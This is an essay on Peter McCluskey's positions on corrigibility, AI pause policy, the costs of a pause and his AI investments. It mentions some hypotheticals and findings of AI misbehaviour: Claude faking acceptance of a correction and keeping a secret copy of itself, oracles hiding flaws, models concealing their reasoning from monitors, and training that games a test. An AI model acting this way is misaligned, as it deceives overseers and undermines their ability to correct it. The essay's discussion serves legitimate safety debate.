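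Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that developers would run out of ways to find and fix an AI's faults before it became fully corrigible. McCluskey replies in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026) that this is a general claim that alignment is hard, and no reason to prefer a different goal. His reply is a fair defence of choosing corrigibility over other goals, but the best available approach could still fail.

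### Who would correct a superintelligence

Harms also doubts that corrigibility would still work with a superintelligence. His plan relies on wise people noticing the AI's mistakes, but a preschooler can't really check an adult's plans, even if the adult wants to be corrected.

McCluskey thinks corrigibility would work. As a corrigible AI learned what its user wanted, it would need fewer instructions, until it was probably indistinguishable from an AI that shared the user's values. The user wouldn't have to understand everything, just as a customer can trust an honest mechanic's advice about wheel alignment without following the reasoning. A preschooler would do no better at training an AI to share a preschooler's values, or at writing good rules for it, than at instructing a corrigible AI. McCluskey finds urgent decisions a harder problem, since there may be no time to ask anyone. His main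 hope is that corrigible AIs would push for a worldwide agreement to slow down any race that created such pressure.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* accused McCluskey of confusing what people mean with what they want. Harms's AI does what its user means. It warns the user about bad consequences, but goes ahead if the user insists. An AI that does what its user wants has to know when the instructions are wrong, which is the value alignment problem that corrigibility was supposed to postpone. McCluskey answered that, with superhuman help, what people mean and what they want would converge for most people, who would give broader and broader instructions. The commenter replied that, to the extent this happens, the AI stops being safe by default. McCluskey's argument doesn't answer this objection, because the broader the instructions are, the more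 the AI has to judge for itself and the fewer chances people have to correct it.

Another objection is that an obedient superintelligence would be no wiser than whoever controlled it. One person's AI could create a dictatorship, and several people's AIs could fight for power. Harms thinks corrigibility requires a benevolent, wise person in charge who can resist corruption. McCluskey asks only that competent people who aren't villains run most of the leading labs and agree to share power.

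Anthropic shares the worry about who is in charge. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its AI to have. Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to accepting correction, but also to avoid clearly unethical actions because it has good values of its own. This conflicts with McCluskey's advice to make corrigibility the only goal. In his review, also titled *Claude's Constitution* (2026), he admits he hadn't adequately considered that developers could simply tell an AI how to prioritise its goals. He is now undecided and will "weakly defer" to Anthropic.

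He still sees ways for it to go wrong. In one scenario, a president forces Anthropic to make Claude help with the surveillance needed to ban genetic engineering of embryos. Claude might decide the change was wrong, pretend to accept it and keep a secret copy of its old self. McCluskey thinks this is unlikely. He is more concerned that an AI that feels obliged to refuse one correction may become less obedient in general. More complex goals are also harder to verify, so he predicts a transition to superintelligence with only "educated guesses" about how well it will work.

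### Using AI to judge safety plans

AI companies hope that AIs will help align later AIs, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach. They accept that a fairly unintelligent AI could help researchers understand what is happening inside another AI, but say that this is no more a plan for alignment than knowledge of atoms is a plan for a safe nuclear reactor. They also say that before solving alignment, people can't trust a more capable AI to do all the work.

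McCluskey thinks the companies' plans may well be as sketchy as the book suggests. His review, *IABIED*, proposes something in between, using the book's division of intelligence into prediction (working out what will happen) and steering (making chosen outcomes happen). He wants AIs that are wildly superhuman at combining large amounts of evidence but have little desire to do anything except predict. To help choose between safety strategies, people would ask these AIs what results each would produce, and would also use interpretability tools, which give evidence of what is happening inside an AI. This would suit a world where people already have the right ideas but don't know which ones they are.

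He had asked a related question in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses oracles, AIs that only answer questions. McCluskey asked why other approaches, such as people writing the AI themselves, would be more feasible if an oracle can't give an answer that people can check for safety without trusting the oracle. A commenter replied that people make accidental errors, whereas an oracle might hide flaws on purpose and might be much smarter than whoever was checking. McCluskey's 2025 proposal for AIs with little interest in outcomes reduces this danger, but someone would still have to verify that the AIs had so little interest.

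He similarly disagrees with the book's comparison of AI developers to alchemists, who failed because they lacked nuclear physics. He thinks AI safety is more like creating an army that won't stage a coup. Tests give moderately promising evidence that the soldiers will usually obey civilian authorities, and the reasons they might not are no great mystery. The major problem is verifying how well their training will hold up in unfamiliar situations.

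Three publications from 2026 suggest that he has identified a real problem but may have made it sound too easy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. This is encouraging because giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. But when they trained models directly on cases like the test, scores improved on the test and not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have been misled.

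Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. If so, developers need to solve verification and also find training that generalises better.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. This is a particular problem for McCluskey's plan, because he thinks the largest obstacle to corrigibility is the difficulty of observing how corrigible an AI is.

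### Whether a small error would be fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even slight misalignment would be fatal. McCluskey quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks they confuse imperfect alignment, where an AI doesn't always try to do what its developers intended, with catastrophic misalignment, where it tries hard to take power from all of humanity.

McCluskey traces the disagreement partly to how each side pictures an AI's values. MIRI tends to think of a utility function, a single formula that scores every possible outcome. If that formula were slightly wrong, it could favour a world without people. He thinks shard theory is closer to how existing AIs get their values. In this theory, training produces many values that become active in different contexts and sometimes conflict. A superhuman AI might settle the conflicts with a rough compromise that gives each value some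 influence. He guesses, "with very low confidence", that humans would then keep a share of the future.

His own earlier writing gives a reason for doubt. In 2024 he suspected that moral rules learned in training would become more like utility functions as AIs got better at long-term planning. By October 2025 he expected AIs' values to remain too inconsistent for that during the most dangerous period, but gave little evidence about the timing. A month earlier he had also repeated one of the book's better arguments, that an AI keeping people as pets could probably design pets it liked more, and might then discard the people.

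McCluskey's pessimism about deals with AIs came from an argument about human honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans evolved an instinctive distaste for cheating because it was easier to evolve than honesty that applied only when reputation was at stake, and that AIs needn't share that distaste. McCluskey thinks human honour is mostly cultural, so AIs could pick up some of it from their training data, but he can't be sure it would hold in such a new situation. He was still doubtful in *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), his review of a more hopeful scenario by the AI 2027 team, where he asked why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word and whether they would have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything.

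The scenario relies on solving this with lie detectors for AIs. McCluskey thinks there is about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection will arrive in time. He also worries about an AI that mistakenly believes it is aligned, which a lie detector wouldn't catch.

### His probabilities

McCluskey has attached numbers to several claims about alignment, and they are easy to confuse.

| Date | Claim | His confidence |
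|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CAIS and normal vigilance by developers will be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI | "around 50%" |
| September 2025 | "we already have the basic ideas needed for alignment" | "about 70%" |
| October 2025 | We already have "the ideas we need to safely reach moderately superhuman AI" | "maybe 75%" |
| October 2025 | "the path to safety involves a focus on corrigibility" | 60% |

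McCluskey doesn't give a p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, in these posts. The 2019 figure comes closest, but the other 50% isn't his probability of disaster, since it includes cases where people avoid a catastrophe by being unusually careful or by using another method. His 70% confidence in the ideas doesn't imply a 30% chance of doom either. Companies could ignore good ideas, and he sees little in their current practices to inspire confidence, while governments could provide more time to find better ideas. His 12% estimate for extinction this century includes causes other than AI. The 10% extinction risk in his July 2026 post is part of a hypothetical by the researcher Tom Davidson.

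He thinks the valid parts of MIRI's argument justify being "half as concerned as they are", which is the best short statement of his position. Taken literally, half of Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty would be almost 50%, about four times his 12% estimate for extinction. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because theirs assumes someone builds a superintelligence soon, while his also covers futures in which nobody does.

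## What he wants governments and investors to do

By mid-2026 McCluskey expected he would probably support a pause in AI development once it became politically possible. He had been much less sure about this in 2023. A pause would cost him a lot of money, since he has put much of his wealth into AI stocks.

### From trusting the labs to preparing a pause

In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for AI development to stop. McCluskey responded in April with *Pause AI Development?* (2023). He liked the basic idea of pausing the training of more powerful AIs, but no specific plan satisfied him. He thought AI researchers understood the risks better than politicians did, and he saw no reason to think politicians' biases were less harmful than researchers' biases. He thought trusting the best labs was about the best the world could do, as long as people pushed those labs to be more cautious.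 He wanted to ask the labs what evidence would persuade them to pause and what they were doing to look for it.

By June he slightly preferred mandatory insurance for AI labs to a pause. Hanson had proposed making AI companies liable for harm from an AI that rapidly became powerful. In *Foom Liability* (2023), McCluskey suggested requiring the most ambitious labs worldwide to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has a better reason to study the risk than a politician or an industry committee does. No insurer could pay for human extinction, and he guessed that liability would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive. But he worried most about overconfident labs, which might still respond to the cost of insuring against a smaller disaster, such as a minor war.

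He didn't expect much even from this. If countries agreed on such a rule, he thought the most likely result, at 55%, was a "leaky ban". Startups would build dangerous AI that fell outside the legal definition, much as Uber competed with taxis without formally being a taxi company. Safety researchers might gain one to five years, but reckless people would do more of the development. He gave a 10% chance to the result he hoped for, a delay of a year or two that also stimulated safety research.

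His advice became more urgent in 2025. In *Waking up to AGI*, he noted that national security professionals had praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book and that members of Congress had begun talking about AI taking over the world. He gave $30,000 to the Center for AI Policy, which advised congressional aides and was close to shutting down for lack of money.

That September, in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, he said the most urgent policy task was an off switch, the legal and technical means for governments to halt dangerous AI development if they decide to. He also wanted governments to require AI companies to ask their best AIs regularly how risky it would be to build the next one. Meanwhile, he wanted policy experts to work out how to slow or halt part of AI development for several years, ideally restricting agents and exempting narrow AI of the CAIS kind. Later that month, in his review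 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wanted to prepare for a possible shutdown around 2027, when he thought its political feasibility would reach about 30%.

He had also lost some of his trust in the labs. He wrote that their leaders all seemed to have admitted at some point that their strategies were a lot like playing Russian roulette for a decent chance at utopia. He still thought they probably understood the risks better than anyone likely to regulate them.

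### Why he would rather halt later

Yudkowsky and Soares want regulations that would delay superintelligence by decades. McCluskey doubts that governments could enforce them today, because people can hide AI research more easily than nuclear weapons. Those who broke the law would probably be less careful than the current labs. A halt could also make matters worse if development afterward was faster and less careful than it would have been without the halt.

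He is especially doubtful about banning the publication of ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw papers like the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. McCluskey recalls that export rules in the late twentieth century treated a T-shirt describing the RSA encryption algorithm as a munition, to little effect. Regulators might not recognise that an idea is relevant to AI. For example, a faster way to multiply matrices looks like ordinary mathematics, but it could reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous AI. Several people might also reinvent the same small advance, so a ban would delay it by less than a year. Regulating chips would become similarly difficult in the long run, because engineers would design powerful ones that fell outside the legal definition.

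He thinks a halt will become easier as AI approaches human level. Better AIs could judge more reliably whether a project breaks the rules and advise on how long the halt should last. Voters would also take the danger more seriously. He attributes at least half of the difficulty of slowing AI to voters and politicians who think AI is mostly hype. He is about 85% confident that some AI will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons before any AI can conquer the world.

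McCluskey suggests that even a misaligned AI might help. If it were about as intellectually capable as Elon Musk, it would have better evidence about its successor's goals than anyone has now, and it might warn its developers because it feared a smarter AI with different goals.

This case for waiting has a serious weakness. McCluskey's 85% estimate is for which AI comes first and doesn't cover how long the interval would be. A few weeks would be little use for negotiating a treaty. He accepts that a halt is more likely to come just in time than too early. His plan therefore depends on takeoff being as slow as he expects, whereas an early halt would provide some protection if he is wrong.

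McCluskey acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably also say that people can't trust the advice of the AIs of 2027. His Musk example works only if the AI expects its successor to have different goals, because an AI that expected its successor to share its goals would have a reason to call that successor safe. His experiment with Claude and Asimov's laws also showed how far a questioner can lead a model towards an answer. Asking the AIs is still worthwhile, because it takes very little effort and a warning could be useful even if reassurance isn't.

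### Plan A

McCluskey's favorite proposal so far is Plan A, by the group that wrote AI 2027. Governments would agree to slow AI down so that safety research could be more thorough, and AI companies would have to share their algorithms. Progress in AI's cognitive abilities would nearly stop around 2035, when AI matched top human experts at almost all tasks. In about 2040, people would hand control to AIs they trusted. In his review, *Plan A, by AI-2040*, McCluskey largely endorses this advice and calls it "a good deal more realistic than most people think".

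He expects limits on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate. Plan A would let production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year, and companies would pay around $200,000 for a permit for each robot. A limit per person would shrink China's lead over the US, while the US would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. Countries would also argue about what counts as a robot. McCluskey would leave robots out of the main deal for a year or two. But he expects a large shock to jobs around 2031 if nobody regulates AI, so American politicians may demand limits before China wants them. He says he is confused about whether to give up on an international agreement on robots.

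Sharing algorithms would remove a major reason for companies to race, but only if governments could suppress secret projects. The plan relies on guesses about how much computing power a secret project would need, and McCluskey had become more nervous about those guesses. He also expects the US government to dislike losing some of its ability to dominate the world. In *Beating China to ASI* (2025), he had already asked who would gain from an American victory in the race.

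Tom Davidson objects that Plan A lets computing power build up while the agreement lasts. He argues that if the agreement collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be faster and more dangerous than without one. McCluskey replies that people would also know more about alignment by then, so he is unsure whether the build-up would raise the risk overall.

The plan also assumes that power would be spread among many AIs. McCluskey gives this about a 70% chance, the same as for reliable lie detection, but doesn't combine the two. If they were independent, the chance of both would be about 49%, and the plan would still need governments to sign.

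The authors' main alternative, Plan S, is a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. McCluskey thinks it would increase the danger from secret projects, hold back some useful safety research and be harder to sustain politically. Under Plan A, economic growth would pay for a citizen's dividend of $45,000 in 2032, but growth would be much slower under Plan S. He also thinks the authors underestimate what it would take to slow AI progress tenfold, which he expects to require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". That is a serious drawback for a writer who calls himself somewhat libertarian. There is probably only a modest period when AI is good enough to enforce such a slowdown and it is still early enough for the slowdown to help. Governments would find it hard to time the slowdown to fit that period.

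### What a pause would cost

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (May 2026), McCluskey tried to estimate what a pause would cost. He was worried about his investments and wanted to predict how strong the political opposition would be.

In his scenario, job losses and alarming accidents lead governments to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons by late 2027. An international agency then imposes a two-year pause from the start of 2028. It restricts data centres above a threshold that roughly corresponds to the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90% and AI progress slows by a factor of five, but robotics continues much as before. After the pause, AI improves half as fast as it would without regulation.

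He compares this with a future without a pause, in which AI revenue grows by 63% in 2028 and economic growth reaches 30% a year by 2040. He assumes that investors are mostly rational and value companies by expected growth and interest rates, apart from a brief overreaction when the pause begins. His median estimates follow.

| Part of the stock market | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
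|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI labs | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

He also expects interest rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with a pause, compared with 11% without any AI regulation. Interest rates tend to rise with economic growth, and AI companies would need to borrow enormous amounts.

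The immediate fall in the S&P 500 ranges from 18.9% to 35.9%, depending on how important AI is to the economy and how much its value depends on training new models. The length of the pause makes surprisingly little difference. A one-year pause leads to a 27.5% fall, and a four-year pause leads to a 29.6% fall.

Much of the damage in the model comes after the pause. AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion with the pause and $201 trillion without it. If the pause only delayed growth by two years, revenue in 2040 would be about $101 trillion, the figure for 2038 without a pause. The rest of the gap comes mostly from slower growth under the regulations that follow. Supporters of a short pause could fairly say his estimate includes much more than they are asking for.

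McCluskey warns that the model's results depend on "some fairly arbitrary assumptions". He assumes that stock prices before the pause are not a bubble, although he had written two weeks earlier that an AI bubble might keep growing for two more years. If a pause burst a bubble, prices would fall further. The model also implies that the AI sector would lose $840 trillion, almost twelve times the value he gives the entire S&P 500, so at least that part of the calculation can't be right.

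McCluskey concludes that the losses would create medium-sized political pressure to weaken a pause. Voters worried about their jobs would push the other way, and he can't predict what national security officials would want.

One commenter on LessWrong thought McCluskey had neglected how explosive the politics would become, since the AI companies' valuations make sense only if AI replaces human workers on a huge scale. Another argued that he was confusing the stock market with the economy, because investors who sell AI stocks buy something else, while the lasting cost of a pause would come from lower productivity. This is a good reason not to treat a 27.8% fall in share prices as the cost to society.

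A third commenter thought two years would be too short to solve alignment. McCluskey agreed that a pause might end too soon, because he expects a messy compromise between several aims, including protecting jobs. He hopes governments will find a way to ban dangerous advances while allowing AI to improve in other ways. The commenter replied that nobody really knows which advances are dangerous, and that complicated rules are harder to adopt.

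### His own money

McCluskey began moving his investments towards AI in the winter of 2022, when he thought financial markets mostly hadn't reacted to it. In *Investing for a World Transformed by AI* (2022), he preferred companies that supply the industry, especially makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and solar panels. He had also offered to invest $100,000 in Conjecture, an AI safety startup, which didn't seem interested in such a small sum. AI was already coming fast enough to worry him, so he was uneasy about investments that might speed it up.

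He passed over Nvidia because its shares were expensive relative to its earnings and he expected more competition from specialised chips. This was a costly mistake, since by his later account the shares returned four times their value in the year after May 2023. He owned some by July 2025.

His older advice also did badly. In 2015 he recommended strategies for people who spend only a few hours a year on investing, favouring small companies and stocks with steady prices. In *Retrospective on My Investing Advice* (2025), he wrote that the results were too discouraging to quantify. Large companies had beaten small ones. Avoiding volatile stocks had helped less than he expected because bubbles had mattered less, and he abandoned that strategy. He also avoided bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, because AI could raise rates by accelerating growth.

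His next recommendations did much better. In *AI Oriented Investments* (July 2025), he ranked the memory-chip maker Micron first, followed by Canadian Solar and the chip-equipment maker ASML. Six months later, a reader commented that Micron had risen almost fourfold, Canadian Solar 75% and ASML 100%. Walmart, which McCluskey had bet against, was up 19%. The reader also pointed out that this was a bull market, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck.

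He made a separate bet on higher interest rates using SOFR futures, contracts tied to a benchmark short-term rate. In his Effective Altruism Forum comments, collected in *All of PeterMcCluskey's Comments + Replies*, he says he bet mainly on rates around 2030 because he expected rates to fall in 2025 and 2026 first.

### His bubble forecasts

In *What's the Current Stock Market Bubble?* (December 2025), McCluskey named three things that could make the AI boom look like a mistake. Governments might outlaw most new AI development, investors might decide that the leading AI companies wouldn't make much profit, or military action in Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. He bet that any of these was more than two years away, and that AI stocks would still be above their prices at the time after the resulting crash. He thought the more likely bubble was in companies such as Walmart, whose high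 share price made sense only if interest rates stayed low.

By May 2026, investors had become more excited. *Progress Toward an AI Stock Bubble* (2026) compares their mood to that of the dot-com bubble between late 1998 and the fall of 1999. McCluskey thought a major top was at least two months away, and wouldn't have been surprised by two more years of growth. He expected one to three more corrections before the top, as severe as those that roughly halved Amazon's share price. Since April he had sold more AI stocks than he bought, and at the end of May he planned to keep selling 1% to 2% of them a week.

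By July, an index of chip stocks was nearly 14% below its June record high, according to UBS's *Navigate AI volatility with diversification and selectivity*. Investors were worried about whether growth in AI spending would last.

That high came less than two months after McCluskey's May post, so a major top in June would have been sooner than he expected. But a 14% fall is much smaller than the corrections he expected on the way up, so it is weak evidence that the boom was over. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because it allows for both steep falls and two more years of growth.

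The worry about spending also bears on his December bet, because it resembles the second of his three dangers, which he had put more than two years away. But investors can doubt that spending will keep growing without concluding that the leading AI companies will make little profit, so the July fall didn't settle the bet.

At 1% to 2% a week, McCluskey would sell only about 16% to 30% of his AI shares in four months, so his plan left him heavily exposed to a larger fall. In May he had guessed that his portfolio might move about five times as much as the market, in which case a 10% fall in the market would cut the portfolio's value by about half.

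### Whether his investments bias him

McCluskey thinks the time for a pause is "not yet quite right," and his AI stocks give him a clear financial interest in avoiding one. At the end of May 2026, Micron alone made up about a third of his net worth, although he hadn't meant to let it exceed 25%. If its shares fell by the 56% he estimates for semiconductors, he would lose about 19% of his net worth on that one company. A pause would also reduce the payoff from his bet on higher interest rates.

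But much of his behaviour suggests otherwise. He thinks a pause is more likely than most people do, has bid up its probability on prediction markets, and sold AI shares partly because of that possibility. He has also given money to the AI Policy Network, to help legislators get competent advice on drafting the rules, and to the Verifiable Compute Foundation, for research on checking that companies obey them. An investor who only wanted to protect his shares probably wouldn't pay to make a pause more workable. If his holdings influence him, they are more likely to affect when he thinks a pause should start than whether he would accept one. He publishes his main positions, so readers can allow for this.

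His investments also give him a strong reason to forecast well, but only on questions where being wrong loses him money, such as how fast AI will spread, what governments will do and where interest rates will go. No investment pays him for correctly predicting human extinction, and his December 2025 post on bubbles explicitly leaves aside whether AI will kill everyone. His profits from Micron are therefore some evidence that he understands the AI boom, but almost no evidence that he is right about alignment.
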